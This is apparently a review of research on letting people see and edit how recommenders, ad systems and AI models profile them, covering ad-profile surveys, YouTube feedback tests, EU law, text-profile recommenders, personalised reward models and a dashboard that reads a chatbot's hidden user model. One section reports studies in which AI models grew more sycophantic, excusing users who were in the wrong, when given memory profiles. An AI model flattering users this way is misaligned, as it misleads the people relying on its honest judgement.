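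The list was five clicks away on a desktop computer, which made it harder to find. But 61% of these people said they had adjusted their Facebook privacy settings in the past year, so some of them might have edited their categories too if they had known about them. The survey didn't ask whether anyone had edited them.

*Quantity vs. Quality* (Bashir, Farooq and colleagues, 2019) studied 220 people who agreed to install a browser extension that copied their advertising profiles. Between January and May 2018, 82 students at a university in Pakistan and 138 Americans from a paid online panel took part. Depending on the country and the platform, 48% to 68% didn't know about the Google or Facebook page that shows this profile, and 72% to 91% had never opened it.

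Among the Americans, 17% said they had edited their interests, while none of the Pakistani students had. The 17% may be high for ordinary users, because 52% of the Americans said they had opted out of online advertising at some point.

These figures are several years old, and the pages have changed. *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?* (2023) notes that Google has replaced its Ad Settings page with My Ad Center. A more prominent page might get more visitors.

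### How accurate the profiles were

Of Facebook users who had a list, 67% told Pew that it represented them very or somewhat accurately, and 31% said it didn't. Ratings were much lower when Bashir and colleagues asked about one interest at a time. They showed each participant 20 interests drawn at random from the person's profiles at Google, Facebook and eXelate, a company that collects data for advertisers. Participants were strongly interested in only 27% of them.

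Both results can be true. Only 15% of the people with a list chose "very accurately", and a list may seem somewhat accurate when a third of it fits. The studies also used different Facebook lists. Pew asked about a page on which most people had 20 or fewer categories, while Bashir and colleagues used a list with an average of 524 interests per person. One of the ten most common interests was Entre Ríos, a province of Argentina, although all the participants came from Pakistan or the United States.

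An irrelevant interest can come from accurate records. Facebook, for example, listed an interest if someone had clicked on a related advert, so an entry could accurately record a click but be a poor guide to what the person likes. Still, asking people about single entries is the better test, because it shows which ones to remove.

Age and gender are easier to check. *The Accuracy of the Demographic Inferences Shown on Google's Ad Settings* (Tschantz, Egelman and colleagues, 2018) reports an October 2014 survey of people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants gave their age and gender and pasted in the contents of Google's Ad Settings page, which showed separate guesses for Google's own services and for its adverts on other websites. Of the 481 people in the analysis, 397 were signed in to Google.

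| Google's guess about signed-in users | Right | Wrong | No guess | Right when Google guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, Google services | 66% | 5% | 29% | 93% |
| Gender, other websites | 74% | 8% | 18% | 90% |
| Age, Google services | 67% | 9% | 24% | 88% |
| Age, other websites | 65% | 16% | 18% | 80% |

Bashir and colleagues cite this study as showing that Google's guesses were right 65% to 74% of the time, but those percentages include the people about whom Google made no guess. Some signed-in users may have told Google their age and gender, however, so the last column probably overstates how well Google could infer these traits.

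The page showed the wrong age for 16% of signed-in users, even though a wrong age is easy to spot and the page let people change it. These users may never have opened the page before the survey, or may not have minded advertisers having the wrong age.

### Small edits to long lists

The interest profiles were so inaccurate that, by the break-even calculation, almost anyone's edits would improve them. If 27 of the 100 interests in Ines's profile fitted her, and she deleted 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, about 24 of the remaining 53 would fit, or 45%. But the Americans who said they had edited their profiles had about the same share of relevant interests as the Pakistani students, who had not edited theirs.

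Bashir and colleagues suggest that people may have over-reported their editing or edited only slightly, or that the platforms may have added more irrelevant interests afterwards. Slight editing could explain the result on its own because Facebook's lists are long. If 141 of 524 interests fit, removing 20 wrong ones raises the share that fit from 27% to 28%. Checking all 524 at five seconds each would take 44 minutes, and Facebook might add more the next day. But only about 23 people said they had edited their interests, so the study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

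### Whether the controls work

Someone who edits a profile still depends on the platform to act on the edit. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014) distinguishes two standards for judging whether it does. An edit meets the weaker standard if it changes the adverts in any way, even if adding an interest in cars leads to fewer car adverts. It meets the stronger one if removing an interest leads to fewer adverts about it. The experiments used AdFisher, a program that controls web browsers, varies their behaviour and settings, and compares the adverts they receive.

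According to *Discrimination and Opacity in Online Behavioral Advertising*, a summary of the project, editing Google's page gave users some choice over their adverts. But visiting websites about substance abuse changed the adverts without changing the page, so a user would have had nothing to delete. Ines could likewise keep getting adverts for glucose monitors even if her profile page didn't mention diabetes.

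Setting the gender to female also led to fewer adverts for high-paying jobs. A woman who corrected Google's guess about her gender would have made her profile more accurate, but might have seen fewer of these adverts as a result.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ran a much larger test of YouTube's feedback buttons. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* draws on data from 22,722 volunteers who took part between December 2021 and June 2022. They installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Mozilla randomly assigned each volunteer to a group that determined what the button did, according to its *Meager and inadequate*. In four groups, the button sent YouTube one of YouTube's own feedback signals: "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or "remove from watch history". In the control group, it sent nothing.

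Research assistants then judged about 40,000 pairs of videos to see whether YouTube kept recommending videos like the ones people had rejected. All four signals helped, but none prevented half of the unwanted recommendations. "Dislike" prevented 12% and "not interested" 11%, according to Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*. "Don't recommend channel" was the most effective, preventing 43%, according to Screen Rant. In the control group, about 23 in every 1,000 recommendations were too similar to a rejected video. At these rates, "dislike" would lower that to about 20 and "don't recommend channel" to about 13.

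YouTube objected that the buttons apply to a particular video or channel, not a whole topic, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*. This is a fair point about "dislike", so Mozilla was partly measuring the gap between what the buttons do and what people expect. A profile line asking for fewer horror films would be less ambiguous because it names the topic.

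The objection doesn't explain why people kept seeing channels they had rejected. In the control group, 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. With "don't recommend channel", it was 0.1%, though most people would expect zero. Mozilla couldn't rule out that some participants had gone back and watched the channel, but thought this unlikely to explain every case.

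Mozilla also tested whether people use a feedback button more when it takes fewer clicks. YouTube's own controls took at least two clicks from a recommendation, and Mozilla's button took one. People with Mozilla's button gave feedback 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for people without it. This difference wasn't statistically significant, because the amount of feedback varied so much from person to person. When Mozilla excluded everyone who had given feedback more than 50 times, the rates fell to 50 and 23 per 1,000 videos, and the difference became significant. The exclusion could bias this comparison, since having the button affects who passes the cutoff, but both comparisons suggest that saving a click roughly doubles the feedback.

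### When a quarter of users try a control

Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues (2015), in *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms*, logged what 3,005 existing MovieLens users did when the site let them choose among four recommenders. These users too had to decide whether a control was worth trying, though they weren't correcting anything about themselves. MovieLens started each user on one of three recommenders, assigned at random, and showed them a notice about the menu for changing it.

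Over five months, 748 of the MovieLens participants (25%) switched recommenders at least once, and 539 settled on a different one from the one they started with. Few users of the advertising pages had done as much, but MovieLens had told everyone about the menu for switching, and its users were unusually keen. The typical participant had held an account for four and a half years and rated 354 films.

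Most people who switched did so a few times and then stopped, and 63% of them did all their switching in one session. This is close to the occasional use Kay expected, and it is enough for a setting that stays as the user left it.

Ekstrand and colleagues also tried to predict which recommender people would settle on, but account age, the number of films rated and the variety of those films didn't help. So the menu gave MovieLens information it couldn't easily have inferred.

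### Newer pages in ordinary language

Feeds and streaming services recently started showing people readable profiles and accepting typed corrections. Instagram launched "Your Algorithm" for its short videos in the United States in December 2025, and had extended it to the main feed worldwide, in English, by June 2026. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), which the company has since updated, users see an AI-generated summary of the topics that influence their recommendations. They can type in topics they want to see more or less of.

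Posts recommended because of a listed interest carry a label, such as "From Running", which users can click to change their preferences. The label should help people remember that the profile exists and see whether an edit has worked. Users can also share their list of interests with their followers, which gives them a reason to make it look good. For example, Ines might add serious Italian novels to her list before sharing it.

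Meta's *User Control* lists the company's feed controls but not its advert controls, so correcting a topic in the feed may not change the adverts a person sees.

Spotify's *A New Era of Personalization* announced the company's Taste Profile in March 2026, initially for paying subscribers in New Zealand. *Spotify tests Taste Profile for Premium users in NZ* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the rollout began in April. Android Central's *All to your liking* describes a breakdown of the listener's recent artists and genres, with a text box for requesting more or less of something. The requests affect what appears on Spotify's home page.

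Neither company's announcement shows how many people edit these profiles or whether they are better off afterwards. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called the early response positive, according to VOI's *Meta Allows Users to Customize Their Own Algorithm on Instagram* (2026). Social Media Today (2026) predicted that "People won't use it, of course". Instagram seems to think that part of the problem is that the page is hard to reach. The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Mosseri previewed ways to open the page with a gesture from the feed. Mozilla's experience with its one-click button suggests that this could noticeably increase the number of people who use it.

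### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, gives people the right to access their personal data (Article 15) and to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed (Article 16). The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted personal data broadly enough to include opinions and assessments, so Ines could demand a correction to "has diabetes" even though the service inferred it. It is less clear when a prediction counts as inaccurate. "Probably interested in low-sugar recipes" may be a reasonable estimate even if it turns out to be wrong about her. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an exam script, the Court held that accuracy depends on what the data are for, so a candidate can't use this right to correct wrong answers. A tutoring system could probably keep its record of Ines's Italian mistakes for the same reason. The Regulation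 also requires companies to answer requests in an intelligible form, but it doesn't specify what would make a row of numbers intelligible, or how far recommendations have to change after a correction. The newer Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and any options for changing those criteria, but it doesn't add a right to correct a profile.

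The law may forbid entries on sensitive subjects altogether. Article 9 prohibits companies from processing data about health, religion, politics or sexual orientation unless the person has given explicit consent or another exception applies. *Facebook Use of Sensitive Data for Advertising in Europe* (González Cabañas, Cuevas and Cuevas, 2018) estimated that Facebook had labelled 73% of its EU users with at least one interest linked to such subjects, and argued that none of the exceptions covered this. By that reasoning, Ines's service should have asked for her consent before it wrote the line about diabetes, rather than relying on her to find and delete it. Deletion wasn't always reliable either. Spain's data protection agency, which fined Facebook €1.2 million in 2017, found that the company did not completely erase data even when users explicitly asked.

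### Comparing people who edit with people who don't

On MovieLens, 83.4% of the people who switched recommenders signed in again at least a week later, compared with 54.5% of those who didn't switch. Ekstrand and colleagues caution that more active users may have been more interested in the recommender menu, so the difference doesn't show that having a choice kept people coming back.

Keen users may be more likely to switch, and that alone could produce the whole difference in return rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keen users return 90% of the time and casual users 50%, whether or not they switch. If 83% of switchers and 11% of the others are keen, about 83% of switchers and 54% of the others will return, which is almost exactly what MovieLens recorded.

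Selection can also hide a benefit. The Americans who edited their advertising profiles may have done so because those profiles were unusually inaccurate. If, for example, just 15% of the listed interests were accurate at first, editing could have improved the profiles a lot and still left them only as accurate as everyone else's.

The Instagram experiments by Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly switching off the system's response for some of the people who had edited. But that design can't show what editing would do for people who never open the page. To find out, a platform could randomly choose which users to tell about the page. Suppose that among users who aren't told, 5% edit and 60% are satisfied with their feed, while among users who are told, 15% edit and 61% are satisfied. Telling 100 users would then produce ten more editors and one more satisfied user, so editing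 would have satisfied about one in ten of those who edited because they were told.

This comparison has to include everyone who got the prompt, because counting only those who edited would reintroduce the selection problem. It also assumes that the prompt affects people only by getting them to edit, which may not be true. After Pew showed people their Facebook categories, 58% of those who had any said they weren't comfortable with the company making such a list, as did 78% of those who thought their list was inaccurate.

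## Tests of text profiles on models alone: does an edit change the output, and for the better?

To find out whether a system uses an edit, researchers can change a sentence in a stored profile, run the system again and compare the two outputs. This requires no human participants, and a language model can write the edits. Much of this work tests recommenders because they output ranked lists, in which changes are easy to count.

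### From a history to a ranking

Most systems with text profiles have the two parts that Radlinski and colleagues proposed, a summariser and a second model that uses the summary to rank items, score possible replies or write a reply. If the second model gets nothing else about the person, that person can read all the information used to personalise its output.

The recommender in *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* starts with sentences from a person's reviews of films or hotels, each with a keyword such as "pool". It gives a keyword higher priority if it comes up often and if the person's ratings for it are strongly positive or negative. In an invented example, a guest mentions pools in 20% of reviews, with an average rating of 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, and breakfast in 10%, with an average of −0.5. Before a correction for statistical reliability,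 pools get a priority of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and breakfast gets 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

The system passes five reviews for each of the top five keywords to a language model, which writes a short profile in the first person. One profile mentions a preference for classic directors such as Bergman and a recent interest in films about Elizabeth I. The system then gives a smaller language model, GPT-2, the profile, a film's title and an unfinished sentence about how this person would rate the film. The researchers trained GPT-2 to complete the sentence with the person's real rating. The system ranks films by predicted rating to produce its recommendations.

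Penaloza, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *TEARS*, took a different approach to the second part. They gave a language model up to 50 of a person's ratings of films or books and asked for about 200 words on the genres, plots and themes the person likes and dislikes, without any titles. Another program turns this summary into a vector and scores items with it. The system can also blend in a vector that it learned directly from the ratings:

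blended vector = *α* × summary vector + (1 − *α*) × ratings vector.

With *α* = 1, the recommendations depend only on text that the person can edit. With *α* = 0, they ignore the text completely.

### One edited sentence

Suppose Ines replaces the sentence "She reads crime novels to relax" in her profile with "She wants to read more Italian novels". In this example, which uses invented two-number vectors, the edit moves her summary vector from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.9). Her ratings vector stays at (0.9, 0.1), because she hasn't rated anything new.

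Using only the summary, a London thriller at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.83 before the edit and 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36 after it. If the system gives the two vectors equal weight, the blended vector after the edit is (0.6, 0.5), and the thriller scores 0.59.

| Book | Before, summary only | After, summary only | After, equal blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| London thriller (0.9, 0.1) | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
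| Police procedural (0.8, 0.3) | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Historical Italian novel (0.2, 0.9) | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Comic Italian novel (0.1, 0.8) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

A simple measure of the edit effect is the share of top places that go to Italian novels after the edit minus the share before it. If the service shows Ines two books, the effect is 1 with the summary alone, because both places go from crime to Italian novels. With the equal blend, the effect is 0. Her edit raises the historical novel's score considerably, but it is still third, so Ines sees the same two crime novels in a different order and may conclude that the service ignored her.

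### Adding a liking works better than stating a dislike

A test of additions to the review-based recommender's profiles used 200 people whose profiles didn't mention a particular feature, such as comedy. A language model rewrote each profile to say that the person liked it. The recommender then ranked 100 items with the feature and 100 without it. The share of top-ten items with the feature rose for every feature tested. However, half of the items ranked had the feature, probably far more than in a real catalogue, so the recommender had plenty of suitable items to move up.

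Rewriting 200 profiles in the opposite direction, so that the person no longer liked something such as beach films, only slightly reduced that feature's share of the top ten. Nearly all the profiles in the training data described only what people liked, so GPT-2 had little chance to learn how a dislike affects a rating.

Penaloza and colleagues ran into a worse version of this problem when they replaced the whole summary with a short instruction and blended it equally with the ratings. "More" followed by a genre moved the recommendations in the right direction. But in early tests of "less", just mentioning a genre brought up more of it, so Ines could ask for fewer thrillers and get extra ones. Penaloza's team avoided this by subtracting the instruction's vector from the ratings vector, and they suggest that a separate program could work out whether the person wants more or less of something.

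Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested edits more systematically in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*. Their system writes profiles from the content of the items themselves. For films, one model describes each trailer, and a language model combines the descriptions of the films a person liked into a profile. Neither model receives any titles, so the profile can't draw on what a language model has already learned about a famous film. The system turns the profile into a vector and trains that vector to match the one an ordinary recommender has learned from the person's behaviour.

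For the edit tests, a language model listed the genres that each profile mentioned. It then made a separate edited profile for each genre, removing the genre if the profile mentioned it and adding it if not. Öncel and colleagues measured the edit effect as the change in the genre's share of the top 20 films, as in Ines's example. If removing horror from a profile reduced the number of horror films from 6 to 2, the edit effect would be 2/20 − 6/20 = −0.2.

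Removing a genre reduced its share and adding one increased it, but the effect was much larger for some genres than for others. Drama was hard to add or remove because about half the films in the catalogue, including many romances, count as dramas. Edits had more effect than in TEARS when both systems used the same underlying recommender. In a similar test with clothes, edits worked well for common products, such as socks and boots, but had almost no effect for rare ones, such as slippers. Editing may therefore be least useful to people with unusual tastes, whose profiles may need the most correction.

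Öncel and colleagues then tested dislikes by changing "enjoys horror" to "dislikes horror". This didn't consistently reduce the amount of horror recommended by a system trained only on descriptions of what people liked. The edit worked in a second version, trained on profiles that also described films the person had given two stars or fewer. So a recommender can learn to follow a stated dislike if its training data include dislikes. That is harder for services that record only purchases or plays, because not buying something is weak evidence of disliking it.

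If Ines's assistant had the same weakness, deleting the line about diabetes would be safer than changing it to "Ines does not have diabetes", which still mentions diabetes. A large language model that reads the profile directly would probably handle the negation correctly, but the programs that turned profiles into vectors in these experiments were much smaller.

People may also be able to edit a profile by example. Öncel and colleagues added items the recommender had never seen to people's histories and had the system rewrite their profiles. This changed the recommendations about as much as editing the text did. Someone who struggles to say more than "I like sci-fi" could add a few films and check the description the system wrote.

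### How far an edit moves things

Penaloza and colleagues tested one very large edit and one small one. For the large edit, a language model swapped the favourite and least favourite genres in each person's summary. They scored each genre's prominence in the top 20 recommendations on a scale from 0 to 1, giving higher places more weight. In one version of the system, using only the summary, the score rose by 0.74 for the genre that had been the least favourite and fell by 0.47 for the former favourite. Without the training step that brings the summary vectors close to the ratings vectors, the changes shrank to 0.41 and 0.26. The effect of an edit therefore depends on how developers train the system, as well as on how clearly the person writes.

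The small edit targeted a film or book ranked between 100th and 500th for a given person. A language model described the item's plot or themes in five words, then replaced one sentence of the profile with a sentence based on that description. The item typically rose by tens of places, so the edit had a real effect. But an item that rises from 300th to 250th is still far from the top of the list, and the person would never see the difference.

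### What readable text costs in accuracy

The review-based recommender predicted ratings almost as accurately as a standard recommender with hidden vectors. Its typical error, measured so that large errors count for more, was 0.941 stars for films and 0.804 for hotels, compared with 0.925 and 0.786 for the standard recommender. If the text profile had made recommendations much worse, being able to edit it might not have made up for the loss.

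The results for TEARS are less reassuring. Penaloza and colleagues based the summaries on people's older ratings, then checked how highly the system ranked items that the same people later rated four stars or more. The table below gives scores for the top 50 places as fractions of the best possible score. Where they tried two language models as summarisers, it gives the better result.

| What the recommender used | MovieLens films | Netflix films | Goodbooks books |
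|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | 0.274 | 0.482 | 0.179 |
| Summary only | 0.250 | 0.439 | 0.153 |
| Summary only, trained to match the ratings vectors | 0.276 | 0.455 | 0.159 |
| Counts of genres only | 0.248 | 0.440 | 0.161 |
| Summary and ratings | 0.287 | 0.485 | 0.183 |

The basic summaries did no better than simple counts of the genres each person had liked, which suggests that much of the extra detail in the text didn't help. Blending the summaries with the ratings gave the best results, slightly better than the ratings alone, but blending also weakens edits. Edits had a larger effect as Penaloza and colleagues increased *α*, while accuracy peaked at an intermediate value. A company that chose *α* purely for accuracy would therefore give people only partial control over their profiles.

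Öncel and colleagues compared their text-based system with seven ordinary recommenders. The loss of accuracy varied widely but was usually smaller when a newer language model turned the profiles into vectors.

| Items | Change in accuracy | Change with the newer language model |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 3% to 6% lower | 1% to 6% lower |
| Clothes | 3% to 18% lower | 1% higher to 9% lower |
| Music | 9% to 32% lower | 1% to 18% lower |

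The music catalogue had about 31,000 songs, compared with 11,000 films and 2,000 items of clothing. A short description of someone's taste can probably narrow down the genre and mood of a song, but it can't easily pick one song out of hundreds that fit. Better language models recovered much of the loss, so it may keep shrinking as models improve.

All of these scores measure how well a system predicts what people chose without editing anything, so they can't show whether an edited list is better. If Ines edits her profile to ask for Italian novels after years of thrillers, scoring against her past choices would count every Italian novel recommended as a miss, and a system that followed her edit perfectly would score lower than one that ignored it. The tests show that edits change the output and that unedited profiles predict behaviour fairly well, but nobody measured whether edits improve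 recommendations.

### Edits written by a language model

In each of these experiments, a language model wrote the edits. Öncel and colleagues gave it a genre name from the list they later used to score the results, and told it to change nothing else. Two other language models checked a sample of the edits to clothing profiles and judged that at least 98% left the rest of the profile intact. People are unlikely to be so careful. Ines might write "something a bit less grim", which doesn't name a genre and could apply to half the crime novels in the catalogue.

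In the small-edit test, the language model simulating the user was told in advance which film to promote, and it described that film's plot. A person who wants something new to watch doesn't know which film they are looking for.

Length may matter too. In the tests of the review-based recommender, adding a preference changed the recommendations only when the edited profiles could run longer than the originals. A language model made those edits and worked the new preference into several sentences. A user who just types "also comedies" at the end of a profile might see a smaller change.

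More importantly, a simulated edit is correct by definition. In the break-even calculation, this amounts to assuming that people fix every error they review and never spoil a correct entry. The experiments can therefore show that a control works, but not that people will use it well. YourNews also responded to edits immediately, but its recommendations got worse because the edits were bad, and they would have been worse still if the system had been more responsive.

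Five master's students judged 50 of the review-based recommender's profiles from each dataset and found most informative and relevant, though sometimes long and repetitive. Because the profiles described other people, the students could check them against the reviews but couldn't tell whether the reviews had missed something.

### Summaries that predict which reply someone prefers

For AI assistants, researchers have mostly tested text profiles in reward models. A reward model gives each possible reply a score, and developers use the scores to train an assistant or to choose between replies. The usual version turns two scores into the probability that someone prefers reply A to reply B:

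P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

A single reward model for everyone has to score replies the same way for a learner who wants hints and a tourist who wants a translation. If it also reads a summary of the person, it can score the same replies differently for each. With the summary of Ines, the learner, a hint might score 2 and a full translation 1. With the tourist's summary, the hint might score 0.5 and the translation 2.5. The predicted probability of preferring the hint would then be 0.73 for Ines and 0.12 for the tourist.

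Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, trained a summariser and a reward model together, using a method they call PLUS. The summariser reads a person's past conversations and writes a summary, which the reward model uses to predict which of two replies the person preferred. The summariser's reward is the logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the reply the person chose, so a summary that raises this probability from 0.6 to 0.8 raises the reward from −0.51 to −0.22. Training alternates between the two models, so the summariser gradually includes more of what the reward model can use.

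In one test, some simulated users cared most about helpfulness and others about honesty. The reward model correctly predicted 58.1% of their choices with no summary, 59.9% with summaries from an untrained summariser, and 69.4% after the summariser and reward model were trained together. A reward model given each user's priority directly got 69.1%, so there was little room for further improvement. Summaries written by GPT-4o, a much larger language model, raised accuracy to only 59.3%.

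The untrained summaries often sounded reasonable. In a simpler test, where users differed only in whether they preferred cats or dogs, one untrained summary described a user as preferring short, factual information. That could easily be true of someone, but it didn't help predict the user's choice. People reviewing such a profile would have no obvious reason to change it.

The gains were much smaller with data from real people. In PRISM, a collection of conversations and ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, the reward model's accuracy was 62.9% with trained summaries and 59.8% without. Nam and colleagues then had GPT-4o answer prompts from 308 people whose data they had not used in training, with and without a summary of each person. The replies written with a summary won 72% of the comparisons, but the people never saw the replies. Another reward model judged them, using what these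 people had said in a survey about the qualities they wanted in an assistant.

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) used summaries without training the model that read them. A language model guesses why a person preferred one reply to another, and the system keeps the explanations that led to correct predictions. It then writes a description of the person, called a persona, and picks out a few of their past choices as examples. A language model reads both and predicts which new reply the person would prefer.

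| What the largest model read | Correct predictions, Chatbot Arena | Correct predictions, PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Examples of past choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |

On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from different AI models, the margins of error were about 4 percentage points, so the persona may not really have made predictions worse. Personas helped a smaller model somewhat more, but for this model, all of the improvement seems to have come from the examples. If the same is true of an assistant that reads both a profile and past conversations, rewriting the profile might have little effect while the conversations still contradict it.

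Ryan and colleagues also checked whether the personas described the right people. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from an AI system, and a language model judged whether each persona was a strong match. With the best summariser, 56% of personas matched the person they described, but 46% to 47% matched a randomly chosen person. Most of the matches would therefore have occurred with a stranger too, as happens with the vague descriptions behind the Barnum effect.

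Nobody edited the summaries in the main experiments with either system. Nam and colleagues say only that it would be interesting to let users edit or remove information. Their experiments show that a summary can steer a reward model, which editing needs in order to work, but not what happens when someone changes one line.

### When a summary is written for another model

Training a summariser to help another model can make the text less suitable for people to edit. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a summariser trained for job recommendation sometimes added a list of jobs the person might like, which steered the reward model towards the right answer. The summaries also tended to grow much longer during training. The researchers introduced penalties for both problems.

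A list like that is a prediction, though it reads like a description. Suppose a service added "likely to enjoy: sugar-free desserts, glucose monitor reviews" to Ines's profile. She could delete the claim that she has diabetes but leave the list because she thought it was harmless, and she would still get the same recommendations.

A model's readable parts can be specialised components as well as sentences. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, divided a reward model into several components and trained each to specialise, for example in questions about cooking or fiction. This lowered its accuracy from 72.9% to 70.2% in one test. In another, adjusting the components' weights using 50 examples of a new set of preferences improved accuracy by 25.8 percentage points, compared with 9.6 for the ordinary version. Changing the weights directly also altered the model's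 preferences in predictable ways. A person could in principle adjust these weights with sliders, though a slider for a topic such as cooking would let them express less than a sentence about their life would.

### Accurate profiles and agreeable assistants

Predicting which reply someone will prefer doesn't guarantee a better reply, because people may prefer to hear that they were right. Ryan and colleagues warn that personalisation could make this problem worse, and *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it does.

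Thirty-eight students at American colleges used a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks, asking 90 questions each on average. Jain and colleagues had a language model write a memory profile from each student's conversations. They gave five AI models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. Another language model classified the replies, and its verdicts matched those of the majority of three human judges in 81.5% of a sample.

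| Model | Sycophantic replies with no information about the user | Change with past conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

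For three of the models, a short profile led to far more agreement than the full conversations it came from. This is worrying for text profiles, but the profile may be only part of the cause. Jain and colleagues supplied the memory profiles with an instruction to personalise the reply, and they suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information in the profiles. A fairer comparison would give the same instruction with the full conversations, and with someone else's profile.

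Some of the increase also had nothing to do with the user. When Jain and colleagues filled the models' context with unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks, sycophantic replies rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real conversations raised Gemini's rate by 12 points, only 3 more. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, showed no significant change with either conversations or profiles, so a model can use information about someone without becoming more agreeable.

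Correcting a profile may not stop a model from siding with the user. For two of the models, the students rated how well the model had described their personality based on their conversations. These ratings had no significant relationship with how often the model simply took their side. Suppose Ines misses one of her Sunday visits to her father and asks whether she was wrong. If the assistant excuses her in order to sound personal, fixing the line about diabetes won't make it more honest with her. She may need to change the instruction to personalise, which isn't part of her profile.

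Accuracy did matter when the subject was politics. Two of the models explained policies on ten topics, including immigration and taxes, with and without each student's conversations. The students rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation reflected their own views. They also rated how accurately the models guessed their politics. Claude Sonnet 4 understood the politics of 45% of the students at least somewhat accurately, and GPT-4.1 Mini understood those of 71%.

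The conversations alone made no significant difference. But when a model had inferred the student's views accurately, its explanations moved about a quarter to half a point closer to those views than when it couldn't infer them. Someone who corrected a wrong political label in their profile might therefore get explanations that leaned further toward their own views.

Whether that would help them depends on what they wanted. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that there is no neutral point at which reflecting someone's perspective becomes excessive. Ines might find a tax policy easier to understand if the explanation starts from concerns she already has. But if she wants to know why her neighbours support a policy she opposes, an explanation built around her concerns would be worse than one written without knowledge of her views.

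Deleting a line about Ines's politics from her profile might not prevent this either. In this part of the experiment, the models had only the conversations and no profile, and many of the conversations were about coursework, cooking or travel. An assistant that can still read Ines's old conversations could infer her views again, whatever is in her profile.

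## User studies of assistants that show people how they are modelled

An assistant may infer someone's politics from old conversations without ever putting the inference into words, so the person may have nothing in their profile to delete. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for unwritten inferences like this in a chatbot's internal activity. They built a dashboard that displayed the inferences during a conversation and let people change them.

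The chatbot ran on LLaMa2Chat-13B, a language model Meta had released openly, so the researchers could read and alter its activity directly. They looked for four user traits: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

### Reading the hidden user model

While the model processes a conversation, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as 5,120 numbers. Chen and colleagues read these numbers with probes, which are small classifiers that each learn to detect one thing. A probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function.

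Suppose the row had only two numbers, (1, −0.5), and the probe for high socioeconomic status had the weights (2, 1). The total would be (1 × 2) + (−0.5 × 1) = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82.

The researchers had no suitable collection of conversations with people whose traits they knew, so they used language models to invent 13,900 conversations in which the user had an assigned trait, such as being a teenager. They added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and trained the probes on the activity at the last word. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on invented conversations kept out of the training.

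Invented users probably reveal more about themselves than real users do. GPT-4 could identify the invented user's gender from the text alone in 93% of the conversations written for that trait. Chen and colleagues had to drop a non-binary category, partly because the invented conversations mixed gender identity with sexual orientation.

The researchers changed the model's internal activity and checked whether its replies changed too, because an accurate probe doesn't prove that the model uses a trait when it replies.

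### Pushing the activity another way

To make the chatbot treat someone as less wealthy, the dashboard subtracts a multiple of a probe's weights from the activity. In the two-number example, subtracting half of each weight turns (1, −0.5) into (0, −1). The total falls to −1 and the probability to 0.27, although the text of the conversation stays the same.

Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes for this purpose, using the model's internal activity at the end of the user's latest message, where the model has the information it needs to reply. They wrote 30 questions for each trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They had the model answer each question twice, pushing its activity in opposite directions, and then had GPT-4 match the answers to the traits. Random guessing would have been right about half the time.

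| Trait | Traits read correctly by the first probes | Answers matched when the first probes did the pushing | Answers matched when the second probes did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 93% | 97% |

The second set of probes was slightly worse at reading traits but better at changing replies. The dashboard percentage and the button next to it therefore depend on slightly different patterns of activity, though they look like a single control.

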